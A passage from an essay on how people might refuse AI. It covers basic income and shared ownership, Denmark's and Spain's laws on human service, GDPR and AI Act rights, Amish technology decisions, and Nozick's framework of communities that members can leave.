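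People would also need to own the right assets. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. In the debate over Davidson's post, a commenter noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A public fund could buy such shares for everyone, but its managers would cast the shareholder votes. Governments could tax or seize the shares, and company directors could dilute them by issuing new ones.

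Shared ownership has another drawback for people who want to refuse AI. If everyone lives off AI profits, Ana's neighbours have a reason to vote against anything that reduces those profits, including a rule that makes her bank keep human staff to answer the phone.

Timing may matter as much as the form of the payment. A 2026 paper argues for passing token taxes, which are taxes on AI use, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. If wages peak shortly before they collapse, the best time to demand a basic income or shares may be when most people feel they don't need them.

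### Refusing to build the replacements

Basic income and shared ownership compensate people after employers stop needing them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, would rather prevent that. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes that societies refuse to build AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, because such AI could replace people. Companies could still build powerful tools. Governments would enforce the refusal partly by limiting the computing power used for any one system.

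This would commit a whole society to opting out, including people who wanted the machines. Some patients might wait longer for a cure. The woman who has cleaned hospital wards for thirty years might have to keep cleaning them, even though a robot could do it. Being needed gives workers power over their employers, but it is less welcome to a worker who can't afford to stop working. Combining Aguirre's proposal with Widerquist's would help, because she could retire to her garden while her colleagues kept the power to strike.

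The refusal would be costly for one country to keep up alone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the strongest economies may be the ones where people have the least power. Training the largest models takes data centres that are hard to hide, so the leading countries could probably check on one another if they agreed to stop training them. But a later government in the United States or China could abandon the agreement, and people in other countries would have no vote on that decision.

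## Legal rights to a person or an offline alternative

A government can require companies to let customers speak to a person, and several in Europe have passed laws of this kind. It can do this alone, whereas a worldwide refusal to build AI that replaces people would need rival governments to agree. Most of the European laws cover digital services in general, but they are a good guide to what a legal right to refuse AI could achieve.

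Such a law would help Ana only if it covers her, and some laws reserve the alternative for people who can't cope with the digital version. She must also be able to claim the alternative without too much time, expense or trouble. Finally, somebody must have a duty to staff it, or the office she has a right to visit may no longer be open.

### Denmark's exemption

In Denmark, everyone who can use digital self-service to deal with the state must do so wherever the law makes it compulsory, according to *Mandatory self-service*, a page on the official website Life in Denmark. If someone applies for a new health insurance card in any other way, the authorities will reject the application. But they must offer an alternative to people who cannot use the digital service for reasons such as certain disabilities, poor digital skills or language difficulties.

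Danes also receive official letters through an electronic mailbox called Digital Post. Since June 2023, anyone exempt from Digital Post has also been automatically exempt from many of the self-service rules and only has to mention the exemption. According to the City of Copenhagen's *Digital Post*, a resident who wants the Digital Post exemption books an appointment, brings ID and signs a statement that she meets at least one of the requirements. A relative can go in her place.

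This is fairly easy for people who qualify. But Ana can use a website and would rather not, so she would have to sign a false statement to qualify.

In early 2026, 238,479 people (just under 5%) were exempt and 4,860,331 were registered, according to the Agency for Digital Government's *Digital Post User-Data*. By contrast, about 19% of Danes lack basic digital skills, according to Eurostat figures cited in Prajapati's *The EU is digital by default, but human by right* (2026). The two figures cover slightly different age groups, and many people with weak skills probably manage with a relative's help. Still, some of the gap may be people who need an exemption and haven't claimed one. Neither figure measures how many people are in Ana's position.

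An exemption from electronic mail also depends on someone delivering paper letters. *Farewell to paper mail in Denmark*, published by swissfederalism.ch, reports that PostNord, the national postal company, stopped delivering letters in Denmark at the start of 2026 and removed its 1,500 red mailboxes. Private companies now carry the remaining letters. People with an exemption kept their right to paper mail, but they now receive it only if a private company finds it worthwhile to deliver.

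### Spain's three minutes

In 2022, Carlos San Juan, a 78-year-old retired doctor, launched a petition about how little service his bank still offered at the counter. More than 600,000 people signed it, as Prajapati recounts. Campaigners wanted a legal guarantee, but the banks offered a voluntary protocol.

Spain passed a customer service law in December 2025. Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025) bars companies from using a chatbot or answering machine as their only form of customer service. The main menu must offer a person at any point in the conversation, and customers don't have to give a reason for wanting one. Companies must answer 95% of requests for a person within three minutes on average, and they can't cut off a caller because the wait is too long. The service must be free, and a phone call to it can't cost more than a standard call. In a dispute,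 the company has to prove it complied.

The law covers utilities, passenger transport and postal services, as well as other consumer businesses with at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in annual turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. Ana's letting agency is probably too small. The law also protects only people who have bought something, signed a contract or received a personalised offer, and an applicant for a flat has usually done none of these.

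Banks follow their own sector's rules first. These rules require them to choose channels that suit their customers' age and digital skills, but a bank can meet this duty by phone, online or in person. The law's preamble acknowledges that many Spanish towns have no bank branch, but the law doesn't require banks to open any. It mostly guarantees a remote conversation rather than the better counter service San Juan had asked for.

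Prajapati writes that the law covers companies and not the state, but its wording is less clear-cut. One clause extends it to the central government's administration, while another limits it to products and services that people pay for. A passenger on a state-owned railway is therefore probably covered, but someone claiming a disability benefit probably isn't.

Under an amendment in Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), Catalonia's public authorities can never require an appointment for in-person service. This matters because an office that sees only people who have booked online isn't much of an offline alternative.

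Spanish companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt to the customer service law, according to CAEB's *Monlex informa sobre Ley 10/2025 de atención al cliente* (2026), a briefing for businesses in the Balearic Islands, so it is too early to know whether they will comply. After that, most of them will have to audit their service every year and publish the results, which should provide figures for judging the law.

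### Wallets, cash and a life offline

By 24 December 2026, every EU country must offer its residents a digital identity wallet, an app for proving who they are and storing documents such as a driving licence. The 2024 regulation that created the wallet makes it voluntary and forbids putting people at a disadvantage for not using it. In law, at least, Ana can refuse it for free and without giving a reason.

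Prajapati objects that this protects people only from having to use the wallet. It doesn't help someone without a smartphone, and it doesn't guarantee anyone contact with a human. The regulation requires that people still be able to use other existing means of identification, but a bank could satisfy this with its own app. The EU wants all key public services online by 2030, and a voluntary wallet could become hard to avoid if other means of identification gradually disappear.

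The European Parliament has taken a more demanding approach to cash. In July 2026, it voted to open negotiations on the digital euro, an electronic form of central bank money. Under its position, countries that use the euro would have to make sure that people can get cash and that businesses accept it. Governments would also have to monitor whether cash is available to older people, poorer people and those without bank accounts. The position is not yet law, but unlike the wallet rules, it would require governments to keep the alternative available and check that it still works.

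The broadest wording is in Switzerland, where Article 21A of the Canton of Geneva's *Constitution* gives everyone a right to digital integrity, including "le droit à une vie hors ligne", the right to an offline life. Geneva's voters approved the article in June 2023 with about 94% in favour. Neuchâtel added its own right to digital integrity after a vote in November 2024.

Geneva's right belongs to everyone, so Ana wouldn't need to prove that she can't cope. It's much less clear what she could demand, because the clause on offline life doesn't mention a counter, a waiting time or a budget. Records from the République et canton de Genève show that, during the drafting, one participant wanted to ask the canton's data protection commissioner how the new right might affect public services. Courts and lawmakers will have to answer that question. Constitutional rights in Switzerland also mainly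 bind the state, so a Geneva bank could probably still close its branches.

### The clerk with a score on his screen

A right to an offline service is different from a right to a service without AI, and a law can provide either one without the other. A customer who speaks to a bank employee about a loan might find that a model has already rejected her and that the employee has no power to change the result. Another customer could apply through a website and have a loan officer review the application without AI.

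Meeting a person face to face can make little difference when a computer program makes the decision, as happened in Polish job centres. From 2014, clerks interviewed unemployed people and entered their answers into a program far simpler than today's AI. It sorted each person into one of three categories, which determined what help they could get. The clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. They may have agreed with most of the results, but they are unlikely to have chosen the same category more than 99% of the time if they had judged each case themselves.

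In *Constitution Never Approved Algorithmic Governance*, Chaudhary (2026) argues for a right to human decision-making in India. The paper begins with Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old girl from Jharkhand who died of starvation in September 2017. The authorities had cancelled her family's ration card because it wasn't linked to Aadhaar, the national biometric ID system. Local officials blamed malaria for her death. India's ration shops have human dealers, but a dealer can't help much if he has no authority to give grain to a family with a cancelled card.

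Most people who ask for a human probably want someone who will listen and can change the decision. They may not mind if that person uses AI to find a document or translate a letter. Others object to AI on principle, much as some religious communities object to other technologies, and would be satisfied only by a service that doesn't use AI. Such a service would be harder to guarantee, because a clerk can consult a chatbot without telling anyone.

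### Decisions made by machines alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has dealt with automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it, with suitable safeguards.
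- The person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

Judges have made it harder for companies to get around the word "solely" in Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a loan applicant whom a bank had turned down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also treated Article 22 as a general ban, which applies even if people don't invoke it.

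That ruling could help Ana if she lived in the EU. If her letting agency's staff simply work down a list ranked by a model, the ranking may count as the decision. The agency could ask her to consent, but it would then have to offer her a person who can reconsider the decision.

In April 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the deactivations, but the court found that, for several of the drivers, this human involvement was little more than symbolic. The drivers had lost in a lower court and spent more than two years seeking a proper human review.

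A person who wants to contest a decision also needs to know how the company reached it. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled for the customer. It held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

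Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because riders had no proper way to get a person to review automated decisions about their work. It fined the company another €5 million in 2024 after finding further breaches.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it to let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken what is now a ban with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a later draft by the member states dropped the change, but the matter isn't settled.

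### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, deals more directly with the clerk who follows the computer's recommendation. It sets rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends.

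These rules protect Ana only indirectly, because she can't use Article 14 to demand a meeting with the overseer. Even a clerk who knows about automation bias may still defer to the computer if he has four minutes for each case and a manager who questions every override. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness is enough, since the bias also depends on the system's design and where people use it.

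The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides, and regulators could use those records. For example, if a bank's staff have overridden its model twice in 10,000 cases, customers who ask for a human review probably aren't getting one.

The European Commission's *Article 86* contains a right that Ana could use herself. People badly affected by a high-risk system can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, but it needn't be fully automated, so the right also covers cases where a clerk approved the system's recommendation, which Article 22 can miss.

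In practice, few people may be able to use the right to an explanation soon. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules on human oversight until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026, but the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rules that define which systems are high-risk. It also exempts operators of systems already in service before the new dates, unless they significantly change the design. On a plain reading, a bank that installs a scoring model in 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never owe anyone an explanation under the Act. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

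*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the consumer organisation BEUC, calls for companies to explain decisions involving AI without waiting for people to ask, and for a clear link between the explanation and the right to complain. Both ideas seem sensible, because someone who doesn't know that AI played a part in a decision has no reason to ask about it.

| Law or proposal | Who can use it | What it costs them | Must there be staff? |
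|---|---|---|---|
| Danish self-service rules | People who can't manage online | A request, or an appointment and a signed statement | There must be an alternative, in no fixed form |
| Spanish customer service law | Customers of the companies it covers | At most a standard call | Yes, but not at a counter |
| EU identity wallet | Anyone who refuses the wallet | Nothing, on paper | No |
| European Parliament's position on cash | Anyone in the euro area | Nothing extra, on paper | No, but cash must be accessible |
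| Geneva's constitution | Everyone | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People facing significant, solely automated decisions | Sometimes a request, sometimes a lawsuit | Yes, for reviews under the contract and consent exceptions |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People badly affected by certain high-risk systems | A request | No, only an explanation |

Ana would do best with Spain's law at her bank and Article 22 at her letting agency. Neither would bring back her branch.

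### Who pays for the counter

Staffed services are expensive, and the cost per user rises as people stop using them. Suppose the counter at Ana's bank costs £300,000 a year. If 30,000 customers use it, the cost is £10 each. If all but 1,500 switch to the app, it rises to £200 each, and a bank that charged them the full cost would soon have no counter customers left. But if the bank has 60,000 customers in the area and spreads the cost over all of them, each pays £5.

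By requiring a free service, Spain in effect spreads the cost among all customers. App users could fairly complain that they are paying for something they don't use. But they may need it later, if their eyesight fails or someone steals their phone, so the £5 is partly insurance. This argument won't persuade everyone, and it would persuade fewer people if the charge were £50.

Denmark's letter service gives a rough idea of what an offline alternative costs. Letter volumes have fallen by about 90% since 2000, and the state paid PostNord an estimated 150 million kroner ($23.4 million) in 2023 to maintain a universal service, according to the Universal Postal Union's *Denmark's postal reform*. Divided among the people now exempt from Digital Post, that would be about 630 kroner (roughly $98) each, although the money supported everyone's letters. A rich country can afford this, but PostNord still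 concluded that letters were no longer economically sustainable.

A right for everyone could also slow the service down, because a blind man who can't use the website may have to wait behind people who merely prefer a human. Denmark avoids this by turning Ana away. Spain lets her in but requires phone lines to give priority to disabled people and those aged 65 or over. The Spanish solution seems better, provided companies hire enough staff. AI could help, since staff would have more time for difficult calls if most customers were happy to let a chatbot handle the easy ones.

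Fraud control is different because letting Ana opt out would put other people's money at risk. If customers could avoid the bank's fraud checks by going to the counter, criminals would do the same. So a right to a human alternative shouldn't include a right to avoid every automated check. The GDPR allows for this, and its preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as something the law may authorise.

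A fraud check can be compulsory without being final. A bank can let AI freeze a suspicious payment at midnight and have somebody available in the morning who can release the money. The Uber drivers wanted someone to consider properly whether they had committed fraud; they weren't complaining that the company looked for it.

### When the power fails

A blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 halted trains, put cash machines out of action and disrupted electronic payments. People carrying cash had an advantage over people who relied on paying by phone. Prajapati takes this as a reason to protect human services as well as cash, because everyone needs these alternatives when systems fail, including people who don't need them every day.

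It makes sense for app users to help pay for the counter, even if they resent it, because it is a backup that protects everyone. Each customer who switches to an app saves time but makes the backup a little less likely to survive, and she probably won't notice until she needs it.

The argument has limits. A one-day blackout doesn't justify a staffed counter in every town all year round, and a stock of emergency cash might provide much of the same protection for less money. Spain's law could leave customers with a right to speak to a person but no way to call one during a blackout. Even if they got through, the person who answered couldn't help if all her records were on a server she couldn't reach. The digital euro is meant to work offline, but it would still need a working device.

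To be useful in an emergency, staff would need paper forms, some cash, the authority to make decisions without the system, and practice at making them. A clerk who has approved the computer's recommendation every day for ten years may have little idea what to do when the system is down. A bank could keep its clerks in practice by having them decide some ordinary applications themselves, including those from customers who want a person to decide.

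## Communities that live apart: the Amish and Nozick's framework for utopia

Ana's bank closed its counters because thousands of customers separately decided to stop using them. Amish congregations decide together which technologies to allow, so a family that does without a car has neighbours who do the same.

The Amish are Christians descended from the Anabaptists of sixteenth-century Switzerland, and they believe that salvation requires life in a church community apart from the world. About 421,200 of them lived in North America in June 2026, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*, which counts only groups that travel by horse and buggy. They belong to 3,285 districts, each a congregation of roughly 20 to 40 households. Other religious groups also resist technology together; *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) reports that Haredi (strictly Orthodox)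 rabbis oppose AI.

### How a district decides

Each district lives by its own Ordnung, a largely unwritten set of rules about dress, work and technology. Twice a year, before communion, baptised men and women review the rules, led by a bishop and ministers who are always men. If they can't agree, the district may put off communion until they do. Young people promise to follow the Ordnung only at baptism, usually around the age of 20, so someone who leaves before then breaks no promise. A baptised member who leaves may be shunned, and her relatives may refuse to eat at the same table as her.

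The Amish ban few technologies outright. According to *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), they worry most that technology can make individuals self-reliant, so they need one another less. Buggies keep members near home instead of letting them scatter, as cars would. Most groups forbid power from the public grid but allow batteries, which Elizabethtown College describes as more local and easier to control.

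Many Amish districts let members use things they may not own. The Daily Herald's *New technology is making us more like the Amish* explains that an Amish woman can ask a neighbour to drive her to the grocery store but can't own a car, and that a carpenter can have a community phone booth outside his shop but no telephone in his house. Someone who has to walk to a phone booth will probably make fewer calls, and the Amish impose this inconvenience on themselves deliberately.

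In *What Technology Wants* (2010), the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes how a new device enters an Amish community. An enthusiast asks his bishop if he can try it, and the bishop often agrees, provided the man will give it up if the church asks. His neighbours then watch how it affects his family and work. You On AI's *The Amish Method* sums this up as provisional adoption followed by deliberation. Kelly was an admiring visitor, and the real process is probably messier. According to Peaceful Societies (2007), Old Order churches banned telephones about a century ago, then bishops allowed shared phones in sheds, and some later let businesses have them indoors.

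The Amish are still arguing about phones. The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a "black-box phone" that divided one settlement. It is a landline telephone that connects to the mobile network and runs off a car's cigarette lighter, and building crews could carry it in a plywood box. It does much of what a mobile phone does, but people can't take it to bed with them.

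### Calling a chatbot from a flip phone

Some Amish people now use AI. For *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), the journalist Erik German visited the Wengerd family in Holmes County, Ohio. Daniel Wengerd, a minister, helped his congregation decide to ban smartphones and social media but allow flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and filtered internet access. He had used ChatGPT to help write his wife a Valentine's note, and she noticed that it didn't sound like him.

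Most of the uses Dupré describes in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* are more routine, including emails, contracts and spreadsheets. Daniel's cousin Ian employs about 30 people in a metalworking business and says he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. Another cousin, 19-year-old John, can't use a chatbot at home and said, "The times when I'm vulnerable it's not at my fingertips."

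A man named Lewis, whose church bans smartphones, needed to research an excavator and had no computer to hand, so he rang ChatGPT at 1-800-CHATGPT on his flip phone, according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*. The smartphone ban didn't stop him from using AI. Neighbours can see a car in the yard, but they can't tell whether a man on the phone is talking to a supplier or a chatbot. Amish rules about objects may therefore work less well for AI than they did for cars and televisions.

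Few Amish people have used generative AI so far, and the Wengerds are unusually keen on it. The historian Marcus Yoder estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online, and that under 10% of those have used generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that is fewer than 2,000 people, though the figure relies on Yoder's estimate alone.

### Why the Amish keep growing

Elizabethtown College estimates that at least 85% of Amish children join the church as adults, and families have five or more children on average. At those rates, each generation is about twice the size of the last. The Amish population has grown by 32% since 2017. With two children per couple, the same retention would shrink a community by nearly half over four generations. Secular families who wanted to live together without AI would probably have fewer children than the Amish, so they would need a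 steady supply of converts, and the Amish attract only a few.

The 85% figure shows that a community can refuse a great deal of technology without driving most of its children away. It isn't clear evidence that they stay because Amish life is better, since people tend to prefer the life they already have, as the surveys about the experience machine suggest, and an 18-year-old who leaves the Amish gives up much more than a low-technology way of life.

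### What outsiders supply

The Amish rely on a lot of outside help to live apart. Their most famous legal protection is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Three fathers had refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after the eighth grade, and a Wisconsin court had fined them $5 each. The Supreme Court ruled that the state couldn't force them to send their children to high school, because doing so would gravely endanger their free exercise of religion. The Amish provided their own vocational training, and the state couldn't show that one or two more years of school would make much difference.

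The court limited this protection to religion. It said that if the Amish had rejected modern values as Henry David Thoreau did when he went to live alone at Walden Pond, their choice would have been "philosophical and personal" and they would have lost. An atheist village that refused AI for philosophical reasons couldn't rely on the ruling. American employment law may be broader. Slashdot's *Religious Exemption from Using AI in Workplace Granted to Humanist* (2026) reports that a university administrator in Kentucky who doesn't believe in God obtained a religious exemption from using AI at work, though this was one employer's decision and applied only to his job.

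EBSCO's *Amish Culture* mentions two more exemptions, from military service in a draft and from Social Security, the state pension system. When the United States had a draft, Amish men could do civilian work instead, and soldiers from other families still defend them. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security in 1965 and extended the exemption to Amish employees of Amish employers in 1988. Those who are exempt give up the benefits, and their church must look after its own dependants. The law also requires the religious group to have existed continuously since the end of 1950, so no community founded now to avoid AI could qualify.

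These protections have limits. In *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit rejected a challenge to New York's school vaccination law, under which the state had fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000. The judges held that *Yoder* protects parents from schooling that could undermine a child's religious development, and that requiring a vaccine does not teach the child anything. By that reasoning, religious parents might be able to refuse an AI tutor that contradicted their faith, but probably not an AI system that screened pupils for disease.

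Ordinary administration can be an obstacle too. First Liberty, a legal group that sides with the Amish, says that Mille Lacs County in Minnesota moved its building permit applications entirely online in 2022. After several months the county brought back paper forms, but with a $50 fee that hardly anyone except the Amish had to pay.

The Amish also need land and customers. Farmland around Lancaster, Pennsylvania, became so scarce and expensive that some families moved to places such as upstate New York and others left farming for trade, according to Bend Bulletin's *Amish still use the buggy, but smartphones are catching on* (2017). Those who go into trade have to keep up with what customers expect. Ian Wengerd's customers include state and federal agencies, which is partly why he needs the internet. If AI made land much more expensive and cut the demand for handmade goods, the Amish could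 keep every legal exemption they have and still struggle to make a living.

### Who pays for staying apart

Smith (2026), in *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country*, reports on a meeting where Katie Troyer, an Amish woman, called on church leaders to protect victims of sexual abuse and domestic violence. She said the church often victimises people again when they speak out. In one Ohio case, two girls whose abuser went to prison told the court that their Amish community had rejected them because they "spoke up and told the truth". Mark Hochstetler, who belongs to an Amish team that has responded to abuse since 2016, told Smith that the community has improved. He fears victims would stop coming forward if the team always called the police.

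The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks the right to leave is the main protection owed to members of such groups. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues that a community may live by rules that outsiders find oppressive, as long as its members are free to leave. How much someone would lose by leaving may affect her decision, but in his view it doesn't make her any less free to go. He doesn't trust the state to correct communities, because states are often wrong too. Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families for decades, supposedly for the children's own good.

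Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, replied to arguments like this in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002). She argued that the people most likely to need a right to leave are often the least able to use it. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and grow up learning that a good woman obeys. By the time a woman wants to leave, she may have several children and no money or qualifications. Other women may not be able to imagine leaving. Okin also asked why a woman should have to choose between putting up with mistreatment and losing everyone she knows.

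Okin's description fits the Amish only in part, since boys leave school at the same age as girls. But a baptised mother of six who leaves may lose her parents, her sisters and perhaps her marriage, and she is less likely than her husband to have had a business with outside customers. Some women do well after leaving, including one profiled in *She left Amish life. Now millions watch her cook in Amish dress* (Murphy, 2026) who became a star online, but we hear much less about those who struggled.

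Her last objection is the hardest for Kukathas to answer. Troyer wants the church to change, and an advocate who works with Amish women told Smith that she isn't trying to get anybody to leave. A right to leave does little for a woman who wants to keep her faith and family. Kukathas could reply that leaders have to treat members decently or lose them. But Amish leaders are unlikely to run out of members, and if the unhappiest women leave, fewer people remain to complain.

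Kukathas seems right that the state shouldn't redesign Amish communities, but wrong to treat what people would lose by making a choice as irrelevant to their freedom to make it. Ana, for example, has a legal right to refuse every AI system in her city, but that right does her very little good.

### Two children who might want to leave

Children raised in these communities haven't agreed to live apart. Justice William O. Douglas partly dissented in *Yoder* because only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had told the court what she wanted. He warned that a child kept out of school could be "forever barred from entry into the new and amazing world of diversity", as the legal education site Oyez Oyez Oh Yay recounts. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults shouldn't close off important options before a child is old enough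 to choose.

Suppose Ruth grows up in a village without AI and leaves at 18. She has never had to judge whether a chatbot is flattering her, and a letting agency's AI model has no data on her. But from her first day in the city, an AI tutor could teach her much of what she missed at school, so AI might make leaving easier for her than it was for earlier generations. She would still need an income. In an earlier paper, *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), Kukathas said that a real freedom to leave depends on a wider society that is open to people who leave their communities. If that society no longer needs Ruth's work, she may not be able to earn a living there, even if it is open to her.

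Suppose Ana's grandson wants to move in the opposite direction. He has had an AI tutor since he was four and a companion since he was nine. He has never settled a quarrel without advice or spent a whole day bored, and he can't grow, build or mend anything. Ruth's village might not take him, and if it did, he might not last the winter. He has been denied the education and means to leave as surely as Okin's young bride was, but hardly anyone would notice because most of his friends grew up the same way.

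So if the state sends someone to check that Ruth knows about the city, it should also make sure Ana's grandson learns to do some things without AI. We don't yet know which of them would find it harder to move, because nobody has grown up with highly capable AI.

It is harder to decide how far to go in making it easy to leave. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified in *Yoder* that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Amish church community. If he was right, giving every child enough schooling to leave easily could soon mean that there was no community to leave or join. Helping people when they leave would do less damage. A fund could give any 18-year-old who leaves either place a year's rent and someone to call when things go wrong.

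### Nozick's framework

Robert Nozick, who devised the experience machine thought experiment, asked in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* what the best possible society would be like. He listed some very different people, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Thoreau, and doubted that any one kind of community would be best for all of them. He proposed instead a framework in which people can found, join and leave many kinds of community.

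Nozick began with a thought experiment in which you can create any world by imagining it, along with the people in it. Those people can also imagine worlds, and can leave yours for one they prefer. Nozick used the term "association" for a world that everyone is free to leave, and "east-berlin" for one that some people are not allowed to leave. An association is stable if none of its members can imagine a world they would rather live in that would also last if everyone in it were free to leave.

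If you imagined a world in which you were king and everyone else worked for you, it wouldn't be stable, because your subjects would imagine the same world without you and move there. For example, suppose a leader and nine followers produce 100 baskets of food a year. Without him, the nine could produce 81, or 9 each. He can keep at most 19 baskets, the amount he adds, because if he took more, the others would do better by leaving.

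This changes if leaving is expensive. Suppose that moving costs each follower some number of baskets.

| Cost of moving, per person | Least each follower will accept | Most the leader can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 19 |
| 2 | 7 | 37 |
| 5 | 4 | 64 |
| 9 | 0 | 100 |

Lies work just as well as moving costs. If the leader convinces his followers that they would get only 7 baskets elsewhere, when they could really get 9, he can keep 37 even though moving is free.

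Some groups have no stable arrangement. If three people can produce 100 baskets together and any two of them can produce 90, then however they divide the 100, some pair would do better by leaving the third. Such a group might split and re-form endlessly, which would be hard on anyone who wanted to stay put.

Nozick knew that the real world differs from his model. People can form communities only with others who exist and want to live with them. Learning about other communities takes time and money, and some communities will keep members ignorant so they don't leave. Neighbouring communities can also harm one another. He therefore allowed for a central authority to settle disputes between communities and protect the right to leave. He thought children should somehow learn what alternatives exist, and admitted that their parents might object.

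The framework is libertarian, but communities inside it could be as strict as they liked. A village could ban private property or AI, as long as its members had agreed and were free to leave.

The Amish already live a little like this. They founded 43 new settlements in the past year, and Elizabethtown College lists resolving church conflicts and finding cheaper farmland among their reasons. A family that thinks its district is too strict about phones can look for a more relaxed one. Moving to another district is much easier than leaving the Amish altogether, because the family keeps its faith and language and can often still visit relatives.

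### The Archipelago and its protector

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined Nozick's framework as a vast chain of empty islands. Anyone who dislikes the existing societies can gather some friends and start a new one. A central government called UniGov leaves the islands alone in most matters, but it stops them from attacking one another, deals with harms that spread between them, such as pollution, and ensures that people can leave, including children whose elders would prefer them not to know about the other islands.

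Highly capable AI could make parts of Nozick's framework more realistic. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that AI could create so much wealth that groups with different goals would gain far more by cooperating than by fighting over shares. If the world's resources grew a thousandfold, a group with 1% of them would have ten times as much as the whole world has today. AI could also translate for newcomers and connect people around the world who want the same unusual kind of community. But it couldn't create more coastline or more land near people's families.

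Some writers also give AI the job of UniGov. *∀V*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Tamsin Leake, imagines a superintelligence that lets people form whatever societies they want while ensuring that everyone in them consents. Such a protector appeals because it wouldn't take bribes or fall asleep, and it could send a boat within the hour to anyone who wanted to leave.

The islanders can leave a bad island for a better one, but that gives them no power over their protector, UniGov, which is the same on every island. Like the leader in the basket example whose followers have nowhere else to go, UniGov could take everything. Philip Pettit would say that it dominates all the islanders, even if it never stops anyone from moving.

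If a company owns the protector, the owners have this power instead. Without banning anyone from leaving, they could be slow to send boats to an island whose newspaper criticised them, or show people on a profitable island gloomy pictures of the others. If nobody can hold the AI to account, the islanders have no owner or court to complain to, and they can only hope that its goals continue to match theirs.

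Having several protectors would help, because a woman whose boat didn't come could call another protector. But this might not last, since Nozick argued earlier in the same book that competing protection agencies in one territory would tend to become a single dominant agency, because customers want the one that wins disputes. The rivals could also agree not to rescue one another's customers. The islanders would be safer still if they owned some boats themselves.

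The protector also can't know whether Ruth is free to leave unless it can watch or talk to her, but her village exists to keep AI out. Human visitors could check instead. According to Smith, a detective in Ohio wrote to Amish bishops this autumn to say that he had not come to tell them how to run their church, and to ask them to report child abuse. The bishops may not welcome him, but he can visit a home without bringing an AI system into it, and he answers to a sheriff elected by local voters. But a visitor who only passes on questions from an AI would still bring its influence into the village.

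### Should the right to leave last for ever?

Anyone who worries about the protector might want to make its duties permanent. This has been impossible so far because the people who enforce a promise die and their successors change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. Engineers could store a detailed description of an institution's goals in many places, with error correction so that it never decayed. AI systems could apply the description to new cases, and other copies of those systems could check them for drift. The paper argues that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, provided nobody was strong enough to overthrow it. It describes what may be feasible and does not recommend it.

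A permanent right to leave sounds better than permanent rule by one ideology, since people could still live in many different ways. We may have to lock in some institutions, such as this right, to stop anyone from fixing the world's values for good. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this kind of problem the lock-in paradox in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

The right to leave is hard to write down in detail. From what age can a child leave without her parents' permission? Does the right cover digital minds, if there are any? Does an AI companion that begs you to stay count as preventing you from leaving? Anyone answering these questions in 2030 would get some of them wrong, and a perfect enforcer would keep enforcing the wrong answers.

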